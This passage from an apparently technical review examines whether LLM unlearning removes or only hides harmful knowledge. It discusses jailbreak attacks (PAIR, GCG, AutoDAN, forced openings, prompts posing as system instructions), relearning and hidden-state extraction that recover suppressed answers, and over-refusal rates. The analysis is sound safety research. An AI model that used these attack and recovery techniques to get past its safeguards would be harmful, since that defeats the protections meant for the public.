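BaseUtil is the model's accuracy before it learned to refuse, and JailUtil is its accuracy on the questions it answered under attack. If accuracy falls from 94% to 47%, the jailbreak tax is 50%, because the tax is measured relative to BaseUtil.

Some attacks barely reduced accuracy, but PAIR, which uses an attacker model, reduced accuracy on school mathematics by up to 92%. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often an attack succeeded and how good the answers were. Souly and colleagues had earlier tested jailbreaks on Dolphin, which has no safety training and answers harmful requests even without a jailbreak. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse.

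PAIR got past the unlearned models of Zhang and colleagues most often, but some of the answers it obtained may be of little use to an attacker. A bad answer doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, though, because the Llama models that failed at arithmetic under PAIR still knew arithmetic. To tell whether the attack or the unlearning made the answers worse, a researcher would have to run the same attack on the model before unlearning and compare the quality of the answers.

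The penalty may also be smaller in stronger models. Nikolić and colleagues saw no improvement between Llama models of 8 and 405 billion parameters. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting.

### What a small percentage can mean

Let $t$ be the true share of harmful replies, $s$ the share of harmful replies that the scorer catches, and $f$ the share of harmless replies that it wrongly counts. The reported rate is then

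$$\text{ASR} = s\,t + f\,(1 - t).$$

If no reply is harmful, $t$ is zero and the reported rate equals $f$. A scorer with 5% false positives would therefore report about 26 successes on AdvBench for a model that gave no harmful answers at all. Solving for the true rate gives

$$t = \frac{\text{ASR} - f}{s - f}.$$

If $s$ were 95% and $f$ were 5%, the 6.54% attack success rate that remained under evolved prompts would fall to 1.7%, or about 9 requests instead of 34.

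Those error rates are invented. Nobody has measured the real ones for this experiment, but they certainly differ between attacks. The role-play prompt produced one success in 520 on the unlearned Llama 2, so $f$ can hardly have been above 0.2% there. Li and colleagues started their evolved prompts from a request to describe what a fictional character is planning. Such a request could easily produce replies that neither refuse nor give instructions, in which case $f$ might be much higher.

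Gao suggests a simpler correction: multiply the reported rate by the scorer's precision, the share of its "successes" that are real. This works only if the proportion of harmful replies is about the same in the new replies as in the set used to measure precision. If none of the new replies are harmful, the true rate is zero, but multiplying by Gao's figure of 0.835 lowers the reported rate by only 16.5%.

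A score of zero has the opposite problem. If an attack truly succeeds on a fraction $p$ of questions, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ independent questions is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably possible:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

With 100 questions, the zeros for forced openings in the table by Zhang and colleagues are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%. For the role-play prompt on Llama 3, where none of 520 requests succeeded, the limit is about 0.6%. But those requests come from AdvBench and aren't independent. Souly and colleagues counted 24 that ask for bomb-making instructions, and Lu and colleagues reduced the whole set to 139 topics. If requests on the same topic always succeeded or failed together, the limit would be about 2%.

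Small test sets also make it hard to rank methods. Seven successes in 100 attempts are consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 14%, and 14 successes are consistent with a rate of about 8% to 22%. The order of the three unlearning methods under PAIR could therefore be due to chance.

### Many tries at the same question

Twenty attempts that each succeed 6% of the time, independently of one another, produce at least one success with probability

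$$1 - 0.94^{20} \approx 71\%.$$

If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, about 71% of questions would be answered at least once in 20 attempts. This matches the 71% that remained under varied decoding after Constrained Knowledge Unlearning, but the calculation is only an illustration, because attempts at one question are rarely independent. If the model always answered 6% of the questions and never answered the others, 20 attempts would still give 6%. Three of the 21 settings that Li and colleagues list are also equivalent, since each makes the model pick its most probable token every time.

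Whether the calculation applies depends on how they counted. They define the rate as successful attacks divided by the total number of evaluations, but do not say whether a question with 21 replies is one evaluation or 21. It seems to be one, because all 28 rates they report for this attack are whole percentages, as expected with one verdict for each of 100 questions. With 2,100 separate verdicts, that would be very unlikely unless they had rounded the results. They may have counted a question as a success if any setting worked, or reported only the best setting. In the second case, a single setting would have produced the 71%, and repeated attempts would explain none of it.

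The attack success rate can also include answers that involve no harmful knowledge. Souly and colleagues found that MaliciousInstruct, the question set used for this attack, includes a request for ways to use marijuana edibles, which GPT-4 answers without any jailbreak. Each such question can add a percentage point to the rate.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, studied repeated sampling directly. Most unlearning tests let the model pick the most probable token at each step, which gives one fixed reply per question. Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 200 random replies to each question instead, and scored each for how much of the forgotten answer it contained. Their measure is the expected score of the worst of $k$ replies:

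$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\right].$$

When each score is 0 or 1, and $c$ of $n$ replies leak, the estimate for one question is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

If 10 of 200 replies leak, for example, the estimate is 5% for one reply and 66% for twenty.

One of their tests used a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and TOFU, a collection of questions about invented authors. The table gives the results at the most random decoding setting. BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO. RULE, their own method, repeatedly samples the model during unlearning and adds any leaked answers to the forget set.

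| Model | 1 reply | 16 replies | 128 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Retrained without the facts | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that existing methods give only an illusion of forgetting seems too strong. The retrained model never saw the facts but still produces 62% of them within 128 tries, presumably because the subject of an author's books is easy to guess with that many attempts. After NPO, the model scores 0.745, only 0.12 higher than the retrained model. That difference is a better estimate of surviving knowledge than the score itself.

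BLUR-NPO and RULE score below the retrained model. A model that lacked the facts would guess some answers correctly, so these models seem to have learned to avoid the correct answers, which is different from not knowing them. This may still be good enough for safety.

The same model can look safe or leaky depending on the decoding settings. When Reisizadeh and colleagues restricted sampling to the few most probable tokens, leakage on TOFU stayed almost flat no matter how many replies they drew.

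*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) also used TOFU, with a second model that rewrote the prompts until an answer leaked. Attacks on four unlearning methods that did well on the usual tests still succeeded 72.8% to 84.3% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the unprotected model. A leakage score above 0.2 was enough to count as a success, and some prompts offered multiple-choice options. When the researchers checked ten verdicts by hand, they agreed with seven. Lucky guesses could account for much of these rates too, but measuring how much would require the rate for a model never trained on TOFU.

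For most harmful knowledge, no chat model exists that was trained without it. Retraining one without the relevant chemistry, for example, would be very expensive, so nobody knows how often such a model would produce something that a scorer accepts as a bomb recipe.

### When a low rate hides surviving knowledge

A low attack success rate can also understate how much harmful knowledge survived. The rate may reflect refusals, as the effect of a system prompt on varied decoding showed. The scorer may also miss harmful answers, as the small judge models in Gao's test did in 35% to 94% of cases. Keyword matching counts a reply as safe if it opens with a listed phrase, even when harmful advice follows, as in the drawing by Li and colleagues.

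A model that writes broken text can get a perfect score on a leakage test. Reisizadeh and colleagues applied NPO to Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and tested it on the hazardous biology questions in WMDP. It wrote gibberish and leaked nothing, however many samples they drew. On the multiple-choice version it stayed at 26%, about what guessing would give, and when they added "I don't know" as a fifth option, it picked that more than 90% of the time. An attacker gets nothing useful from such a model by asking it questions, but the score doesn't show whether the information is still inside. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), the same group recovered answers from the hidden states of unlearned models that no longer gave them.

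### What a report should include

A remaining success rate is hard to interpret without the following information:

- **The counts:** the number of successes and questions, a confidence interval, the number of attempts per question, and whether one success was enough.
- **The scorer's errors:** how often it is wrong in each direction on hand-labelled replies from the unlearned model under the same attack. Gao recommends a similar check on a labelled sample. Figures from another model's replies may not apply, especially if unlearning has made the text vague or garbled.
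- **A comparison:** the same attack on the original model, with the accuracy of both sets of answers, and on a model that never learned the material where one exists.
- **The surviving replies:** how many were disguised refusals, nonsense, vague, wrong or correct.

For evolved prompts on Llama 2 and AdvBench, the last item would have meant reading 34 replies.

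## Is the knowledge removed, or only harder to reach?

Reading the 34 replies would show what people can still get from the unlearned Llama 2 by asking. It would not explain why the attack failed on the other 486 requests. The model may have lost the knowledge it needed to answer them, or it may still have that knowledge but no longer produce it.

### Three possible outcomes

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal through a thought experiment. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine that it dated from 1949 instead and that a model had learned this year in training. Its weights would differ a little from those of the real model. If unlearning removes the fact, nobody should be able to tell from the weights afterwards which year was correct. In symbols,

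$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $Y$ is the correct answer, $\theta$ stands for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning procedure. $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition suits only facts that people can't guess, since general knowledge is enough to rule out a founding date in the Middle Ages.

A model can also suppress the year at the output, where the last few layers make the token 1948 improbable even though earlier layers still retrieve it. Alternatively, once the model detects that a text is about international organisations, its hidden states can become so disturbed that retrieval fails, although the weights that stored the year haven't changed.

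Anyone who asks for the year gets a wrong answer in all three cases. Other tests should tell them apart:

| Test on the unlearned model | Removed | Suppressed at the output | Disrupted when the topic is recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the question | Wrong answer | Wrong answer | Wrong answer or gibberish |
| Read the middle layers during the question | No trace of the answer | Answer present | Answer faint or missing |
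| Reverse the change in a small part of the network | Still wrong | Answer returns | Answer returns |
| Fine-tune on other forgotten facts | Still wrong | Answer returns | Answer returns |

These are pure cases. Training could remove some facts and hide others.

### The relearning test

Fine-tuning an unlearned model on the forgotten material nearly always brings the material back, but this is weak evidence that the model still had the knowledge, because the fine-tuning may have taught it again. Earlier researchers looked at how quickly the material returned, but they had no baseline for judging what speed would suggest that the knowledge was never removed.

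Deeb and Roger avoided the problem by choosing facts that don't help with one another. They unlearned a set of these facts, split it at random, fine-tuned the model on four fifths (628 questions) and tested it on the remaining fifth (157 questions). Knowing when a battle took place doesn't help a model work out when a particular treaty was signed, so a model that had lost the treaty's date would have to guess. If unlearning had only hidden the dates, fine-tuning that recovered some of them could also recover the rest.

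To check that the retraining didn't teach the test facts by accident, they also invented names and birth years and retrained a model that had never seen them. Its best score on the held-back birth years was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and three methods: gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers. The facts were real ones from pretraining, including the years of twentieth-century events and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions. They report

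$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}},$$

with both accuracies measured on the held-back facts. For facts from pretraining it was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning had cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on other questions.

The 88% recovery rate overstates how many of the facts survived, because guessing also earns points. If the original model scores 70%, for example, a model that had lost everything would still have a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% corresponds to a score of 61.6%, which keeps about 81% of the original's advantage over guessing. Even with this correction, most of the information was still there.

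The pressure to keep useful abilities doesn't explain why the knowledge remained. Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the facts it was supposed to keep had fallen to 25%, and retraining still restored much of the forgotten material. They often saw the same result with no retain term. The Constrained Knowledge Unlearning paper attributes the harmful capability that remained after its unlearning to harmful content in the weights it locked. Deeb and Roger didn't test locking, but knowledge survived in their experiments even without any protection, so locked weights may not be the full explanation.

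The test can also suggest that unlearning removed the knowledge. When the model first learned the invented birthdays through fine-tuning and then unlearned them, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient ascent and for training on wrong answers, though it stayed high for RMU. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, 35% is close to what a model with no memory of them would get. Facts added by a short round of fine-tuning may be stored more superficially than facts from pretraining. Experiments with invented facts, such as those using TOFU, may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for real hazardous knowledge.

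To check that the test would detect hidden facts, Deeb and Roger built a model that was certain to contain some. They trained the first half of the layers on birthdays, then froze that half and ran unlearning only on the second. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays targeted for unlearning and stayed at 82% on those the model was supposed to keep. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the targeted birthdays back to 83%.

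A low recovery rate does not guarantee removal. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, uncovering some would not uncover the others. The test also needs independent facts, but many harmful requests ask for procedures, which share steps and draw on general skills. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that the test can't handle skills such as programming. Fine-tuning on harmful answers also makes a chat model more willing to comply, so if someone retrained the model from Constrained Knowledge Unlearning on half of the AdvBench answers and it then answered the other half, hidden knowledge would be only one possible reason. The method's developers did not report any relearning test.

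### How 23 unlearned models hide their answers

Relearning shows that the information survived, but not how the model hid it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, looked for the mechanism in published models that other groups had unlearned on WMDP-cyber, the cybersecurity part of the benchmark. They conclude that most of the methods appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. The figures below come from a Chinese news article on the research, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026).

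WMDP-cyber has 1,987 multiple-choice questions. In the usual test, the model answers with a letter from A to D, and some of the unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap also removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the full text of the four answers. The results of the two tests can differ, because a model that answers "A" to every question scores about 25% on the first but may still assign the highest probability to the text of the right answer.

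In 14 of the 23 models, the correct text still ranked first for most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning. This is weaker evidence that the knowledge remains than it looks, because some correct answers sound more plausible than the alternatives, and a model is more likely to have answered those questions correctly before unlearning. A model that had never read about cybersecurity might also rank many of them correctly, so random ranking is too low a baseline.

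The experiments on the models' internals are more convincing. In several models, Shone and Dunlap returned a few dozen neurons, out of about 460,000, to their state before unlearning, and some of the suppressed answers ranked first again. A neuron here is one unit of an MLP block, which adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by how strongly the neuron activates. Restoring these neurons could in principle have put the missing facts back into the models, but a few dozen seem too few for that. In the companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get even one fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. According to 新智元, it took between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts they tried.

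Another experiment gives stronger evidence that the knowledge remained. Unlearning had shifted the hidden states for cybersecurity questions in a common direction. For two methods, K-FADE and CUT, Shone and Dunlap cancelled this shift and changed nothing else. The models then ranked the correct answer first on 72% to 84% of questions, up from 32% to 47%. A single direction used for every question can't contain the answers to hundreds of different questions, so the models must already have had them. The starting shares were all below half, so if they cover the same questions as the count of 14, that count excludes these models, and knowledge survived in more than 14 of the 23.

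The models hid their answers in two ways, which match the two kinds of hiding in the table above.

Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO (a simplified variant of NPO) and TAR (a method meant to resist tampering) suppressed the answer at the output. The correct answer seemed to form partway through the network and then get overridden near the end. Training did this crudely, by making neurons that were active on all kinds of text fire 3 to 50 times more strongly, or several hundred times for TAR.

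In other models, cybersecurity text itself disturbed the calculations. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves. The methods with the most impressive multiple-choice results worked this way. RMU's objective nearly requires such a trigger, because a model must distinguish hazardous text from everything else before it can send that text to a meaningless point. The texts in the forget set would then partly determine what sets off the trigger.

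Refusal appears to explain little of how unlearning hides knowledge. A LessWrong post, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, tested models that had been unlearned on the biology part of WMDP, using six methods. Its author looked for a direction in the hidden states that controlled refusal, and found a clean one for only one method, a variant of RMU. Removing that direction cut the model's refusal rate from 98% to 0%. A safety tester who looks only for refusals would miss most of what unlearning does to these models.

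### Answers that remain in the hidden states

Reisizadeh and colleagues give a mathematical reason why a model's hidden states can still contain a fact that its output doesn't reveal. The last step of a language model turns a hidden state $R$ into one score per token, $V = WR + b$, and then turns the scores into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores. With two tokens, scores of 2 and 0 give probabilities of about 88% and 12%, and so do scores of 7 and 5. So if moving $R$ in some direction $v$ raises every score equally, information stored along $v$ has no effect on what the model writes.

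They measure how far a direction of length 1 is from this ideal by

$$\varepsilon = \min_{\lambda}\,\left\| Wv - \lambda\mathbf{1} \right\|_\infty,$$

the largest amount by which any token's score departs from a shared change $\lambda$. Let $S$ be the sensitive fact, $Z$ the next token, $C$ the text so far, and $\mu_S$ the average position of the hidden state along $v$ for a given value of $S$. With random noise of variance $\tau^2$ along $v$, they show that

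$$I(S; Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S), \qquad I(S; R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right),$$

where $N(\mu_S)$, the entropy power, reflects how widely $\mu_S$ is spread. The bound on the left falls to zero when $\varepsilon$ does. The one on the right doesn't contain $\varepsilon$ at all, so the hidden state can hold as much information as before. This proves that unlearning could leave a model in such a condition, but whether it does is a matter for experiment.

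Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a small decoder for each layer to produce forgotten answers from that layer's hidden states. Each decoder started as a copy of the model's output layer. They trained the decoders on part of the forget set and tested them on questions they had kept back. One test question, from a collection of news articles, was about the year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, which was 2005. Llama 2 answered 2004 after NPO and 2000 after SimNPO. For both models, the decoder three layers before the last gave 2005, as one would expect if the final layers were suppressing the answer.

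They found substantial leakage of this kind on fictional authors, news articles and the hazardous questions in WMDP. They also found it in models unlearned with RMU, whose hidden states had seemed free of the information when tested with simpler probes that only had to choose among four answers. RMU acts at one chosen layer, so earlier layers may carry the information much as before.

Overlapping questions and lucky guesses can also raise a decoder's score, so the fairest baseline would be a decoder trained the same way on a model whose training data excluded the forget set.

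### Methods that aim at deeper removal

If hidden states still contain the answers, one remedy is to train the model against decoders that extract them. Reisizadeh and colleagues do this with a method called PARS. During unlearning, decoders at several layers keep learning to extract the forgotten answers while the model learns to make extraction harder. On TOFU, the model's ordinary replies no longer contained any forgotten answers by the paper's measure, and leakage over 64 sampled replies fell by 82.7%.

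Reisizadeh and colleagues also tested PARS against a relearning attack, a short round of fine-tuning on a small part of the forgotten news articles. They compared it with SAM, an earlier method designed to resist such attacks. After the attack, the PARS model reproduced 61% less of the articles word for word than the SAM model, but its score on questions about their content was only 19% lower. Exact wording matters a great deal for copyright, but a person looking for dangerous instructions needs only the content.

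Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeLLM*, claim that their method makes forgetting irreversible. It detects a harmful reply, finds the token that contributes most to the harm, and traces that token to the MLP layers with the greatest influence on it. It then edits those layers directly. For one layer, the change in weights $\Delta$ solves

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \left\| \Delta K_s - E \right\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \left\| \Delta K_c \right\|_F \le \theta \left\| K_c \right\|_F.$$

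$K_s$ holds the internal inputs that lead to the harmful token, and $E$ is the change in output needed to replace that token. $K_c$ holds inputs from ordinary text, and $\theta$ limits how much the edit may disturb them.

Li and colleagues have not shown that the forgetting is irreversible, because they report no fine-tuning or relearning test. Their evidence for irreversibility consists of jailbreak attacks, perplexity and the probabilities of individual words. In one reply about forging documents, the probability of the word "counterfeit" fell from 0.35 to 0.000000006, but this covers only one wording of the procedure. Jailbreaks still succeeded 4.2% to 7.9% of the time.

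In one of Li and colleagues' own examples, however, Vicuna, a chat model derived from Llama, kept knowledge that could be used for harm. Before unlearning, it suggested poisoning a dog with a muscle-relaxing drug. After unlearning, it could still explain in detail what the drug does to the body. This proves, as Li and colleagues say, that the method preserves medical knowledge, but the same knowledge would help a poisoner.

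Their comparison with earlier methods measures Constrained Knowledge Unlearning a second time. Across two sets of jailbreak questions and three models, attacks succeeded 6.1% to 8.4% of the time against that method, 5.7% to 7.9% against SafeLLM, and 6.7% to 8.7% against Eraser and Safe Unlearning. The rates for the original models were 72% to 90%. The unlearning methods change the weights in very different ways, yet their rates are similar. The remaining successes may come partly from what the tests have in common, such as the attack prompts or scoring errors, and not only from knowledge that each method failed to reach.

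Some developers have tried to stop fine-tuning from restoring harmful capabilities. RepNoise adds noise to the hidden states of harmful text so that an attacker has little information to recover. Deeb and Roger ran their relearning test on a model released by RepNoise's developers and, after a wide search over training settings, reached the same accuracy as by fine-tuning the original model. This kind of defence may work at one learning rate and fail at another, so a claim of resistance is only as reliable as the search over training settings that supports it.

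### Chat services and downloadable weights

Hiding the knowledge may be enough if people can reach a model only through a chat service. The company keeps the weights on its own computers, so users can't restore neurons, cancel a shift in the hidden states or attach a decoder to the middle layers. Li and colleagues had this setting in mind when they proposed in the WMDP paper that companies should unlearn hazardous knowledge before offering a model to the public. Deeb and Roger agree that removal is more than safety strictly requires, because it may be enough to make the information hard to reach.

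A company can also add other defences to a chat model, such as the system prompt that stopped most varied-decoding attacks on Constrained Knowledge Unlearning. It can watch for suspicious use and patch the model when a new attack appears. But if it lets customers fine-tune the model, it gives them a way to bring back hidden knowledge.

It is difficult to know when the information has become hard enough to reach, because nobody can try every possible prompt. RMU withstood many automated attacks, but people later broke it with attacks written by hand. Deeb and Roger see this as a reason to aim for removing the information, even in a chat model.

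Gupta and colleagues, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, found that prompts alone can often extract facts a model was trained to forget. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on facts about 200 invented authors, then trained it to forget two of those authors with NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers. By the standard measure of forgetting, the SimNPO model was almost indistinguishable from one that had never learned the facts, scoring 0.999 out of 1. Yet 74.7% of attempts with attack prompts made it leak, not far below the rate without unlearning.

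Prompts that claimed authority or imitated a system-level instruction worked best, succeeding in 82.5% to 90% of attempts across the four methods. Multiple-choice prompts worked least well, at 45% to 70%. Translating the 40 questions into seven other languages, with no other change, gave a leakage rate of 2.95%. That rate is based on word overlap with a reference answer and isn't directly comparable to the others, but it suggests that the methods hid the knowledge better from plain questions than from deliberate attacks.

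The study has clear limits as evidence about dangerous knowledge. It tests invented facts rather than harmful ones, and the model learned them by fine-tuning shortly before unlearning. Many of the facts can also be guessed. In the example that Gupta and colleagues print, the attacked model correctly gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, but a model never trained on facts about him might well give the same answer.

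Hiding harmful knowledge is not enough when a model's weights can be downloaded. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the company's system prompt, try unlimited prompts, and change the weights. The company can't recall the copies or repair them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning can often easily undo protections added after pretraining, although the effort varies. Filtering the data before pretraining often takes much more computation to undo.

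Most of the experiments on unlearning and jailbreaks use Llama models, whose weights are available for download. These experiments measure attack success on the assumption that the attacker doesn't change those weights. This assumption is odd for the searched-suffix attack, which in its original form needs the weights, because an attacker who has them could fine-tune the model instead.

Removing the knowledge wouldn't make a downloadable model permanently safe, because an attacker could find the missing material elsewhere and teach it to the model. But if unlearning only hides the knowledge, the attacker may not need to find all of it, because fine-tuning on the part they already have can bring back facts they never knew.

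## Does forgetting spread to harmful knowledge that was not in the data?

Retraining an unlearned model on some forgotten facts can bring back others. Similarly, unlearning some harmful answers seems to make a model less likely to give other harmful answers that were not in the forget set. Zhang and colleagues call this the ripple effect. In their example, a model that unlearns the steps of a theft also stops explaining how to build a bomb. If the effect is strong, a forget set doesn't have to list every danger, and gaps in it can't explain many of the attacks that still succeed.

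### Trained and held-out questions

Zhang and colleagues randomly split the 200 plain requests in HarmBench into 100 for training and 100 for testing. An uncensored Llama 3 wrote the harmful answers, GPT-4o wrote the refusals, and the researchers checked both by hand. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B under seven conditions. Five came from the earlier comparison, and two were versions of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the refusal over the harmful answer. The DPO setting $\beta$ limits how far apart the probabilities of the two responses move. With a small $\beta$, the harmful answer becomes about as improbable as it does after unlearning.

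The test put new questions inside jailbreak prompts, which the training data did not contain. The table shows attack success rates in percent for Safe Unlearning, with the undefended models for comparison.

| Attack | Llama, no defence, held-out | Llama, trained | Llama, held-out | Mistral, no defence, held-out | Mistral, trained | Mistral, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 25 | 0 | 0 | 67 | 0 | 1 |
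| Ten handwritten prompts | 67.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 74.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Evolved prompt (AutoDAN) | 91 | 3 | 1 | 94 | 1 | 4 |
| Searched suffix (GCG) | 73 | 4 | 4 | 87 | 2 | 5 |
| Attacker model (PAIR) | 80 | 14 | 15 | 73 | 17 | 26 |
| Forced opening | 87 | 0 | 0 | 92 | 0 | 0 |

On Llama, including a question's answer in the forget set made little difference. PAIR succeeded on 14 of the questions whose answers were included and 15 of the others. Lu and colleagues suggested that Eraser's failures came from topics missing from the forget set, but that explains almost none of the failures here.

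They matter more on Mistral. The difference between 17 and 26 successes could be due to chance on its own, but PAIR also did better on the held-out questions against the other four methods that lower the probability of harmful answers. The undefended model was about equally vulnerable on both sets (74% and 73%), so the held-out questions were not easier to attack in general, and part of the protection against PAIR apparently didn't carry over to them.

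The random split makes this a fairly easy test of spread, because it can put related requests in both the training and held-out sets. For example, one training answer tells a minor to buy a handgun with a fake ID, and one held-out answer recommends a false ID for getting a bomb through an airport.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters and got similar results. The success rate of searched suffixes on held-out questions fell from 53–65% to 1–5%. In the SafeLLM paper, Li and colleagues also report strong defence on harmful questions that were not in the training data. One of their examples was the sharp drop in the probability of "counterfeit".

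### Perplexity and attack success

Zhang and colleagues also measured how improbable harmful answers to the held-out questions were under each model. In the next table, the success rate is averaged over the six attacks above, and over-refusal is the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that the model refused.

| Training | Llama, attack success | Llama, perplexity | Llama, over-refusal | Mistral, attack success | Mistral, perplexity | Mistral, over-refusal |
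|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 71% | 1.71 | 4.0% | 81% | 1.84 | 2.8% |
| Refusal training | 62% | 1.74 | 4.4% | 62% | 1.96 | 5.6% |
| DPO, large $\beta$ | 27% | 2.2 | 8.8% | 16% | 39.9 | 17.6% |
| RMU | 5% | 33,700 | 11.6% | 19% | 4,580 | 2.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 1.76 million | 5.2% | 6% | 21,500 | 10.0% |
| Safe Unlearning | 3% | 589,000 | 29.6% | 6% | 763,000 | 7.2% |
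| DPO, small $\beta$ | 3% | 855,000 | 35.6% | 4% | 16.7 million | 24.4% |

Most attacks succeed when perplexity is around 2 after refusal training, but no more than about 6% succeed when it is above 20,000. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a defence has to make harmful answers sufficiently improbable, and the results at the two extremes of the table support this.

In between, perplexity and attack success are much less closely related. On Llama, DPO with a large $\beta$ raised perplexity only from 1.71 to 2.2 but cut attack success from 71% to 27%. On Mistral, RMU's perplexity is over a hundred times that of large-$\beta$ DPO, yet attacks on the RMU model succeed slightly more often. Very high perplexity doesn't seem to give extra protection. Qwen2.5-3B reached a perplexity of $2.6 \times 10^{14}$, and searched suffixes still succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 1% for the 32-billion-parameter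 model at $2.8 \times 10^{8}$.

Constrained Knowledge Unlearning probably stops training at a perplexity of about 4.5. That is between the perplexities of the two large-$\beta$ DPO results, where 27% and 16% of attacks succeeded. The models, attacks and scorers differ too much to predict an attack success rate from this, but it fits the idea that stopping early left many answers that attacks could still elicit.

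The highest perplexities are also too high to be a sign of forgetting. A model that gave each of the 128,256 tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of 128,256 on any text. After Safe Unlearning, Llama's perplexity on the held-out harmful answers was 589,000. A model that had lost only the relevant chemistry would still predict words like "the" and "of" in the usual places, so its perplexity would be far lower. A perplexity above the vocabulary size means that the model gives these answers, including many of their ordinary words, less probability than uniform guessing would.

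Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they combined the answers. If they averaged the perplexities of separate answers, a few extreme values could dominate the result.

### Have the models lost knowledge or learned to avoid certain answers?

Zhang and colleagues think the ripple effect comes from similarities among harmful answers. In the plot of hidden states described earlier, harmful answers were also separate from harmless ones, even though the researchers had left the questions blank. Training that suppresses some harmful answers could easily affect the rest. Harmful answers also share steps. In the airport answer, the probability of the step involving a false ID fell from 0.153 to 0.00000017.

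The plot is suggestive, but the harmless answers came from harmless questions, so the two groups differ in subject as well as harmfulness. A better test would vary how similar the training and test answers are and check whether the amount of forgetting changes too.

Another possible explanation is that the models learned to avoid a style of answer. Zhang and colleagues found that unlearning also suppressed stock openings such as "Here's a plan". In the answer to a held-out request for ways to sabotage a high-security laboratory, the probability of the opening "Here are some ways to" fell by a factor of about 14 billion. In a held-out answer about hiring a hitman, the probability of "criminal" fell by a factor of about 12,000. The opening contains nothing an attacker could use, yet its probability fell by a factor about a million times larger than that for "criminal".

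When the question was about business etiquette in Japan, though, the probability of "Here" barely moved, from 0.934 to 0.928, so the models haven't simply learned to avoid the phrase. The suppression also extends past the opening, since a forced-opening attack, which supplies those words itself, failed on every question after Safe Unlearning. Signs of harm in the request, or in the answer so far, seem to make any continuation of the answer improbable.

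Harmless questions help show whether a model has lost knowledge or is only avoiding harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 harmless questions that drew on knowledge in the forgotten answers. After Safe Unlearning, Llama gave detailed and useful replies to 97% of them and Mistral to 99%. One forgotten answer included advice to hide one's location while downloading pirated files by using a VPN, a service that routes internet traffic through another computer. When asked about legal uses of a VPN, the unlearned Llama still explained that it masks a user's IP address.

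Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence that unlearning spares harmless knowledge. It also shows that the fact stayed in the model and only its use in a harmful answer became unlikely.

The over-refusal test used XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a computer process. After Safe Unlearning, Llama declined 74 of them (29.6%), up from 10 without the added defence. The same model answered nearly every harmless question about the related knowledge, so its refusals apparently depended more on a question's wording than on the knowledge needed to answer it.

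The refusals in the training data don't explain this increase by themselves, because refusal training used the same refusals and led Llama to decline only 4.4% of harmless questions. Protection doesn't require such a high rate either. Circuit breakers gave Llama similar protection with an over-refusal rate of 5.2%, although that rate could miss harmless questions that received gibberish, which circuit breakers tend to produce instead of refusals.

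### Evidence from other research groups

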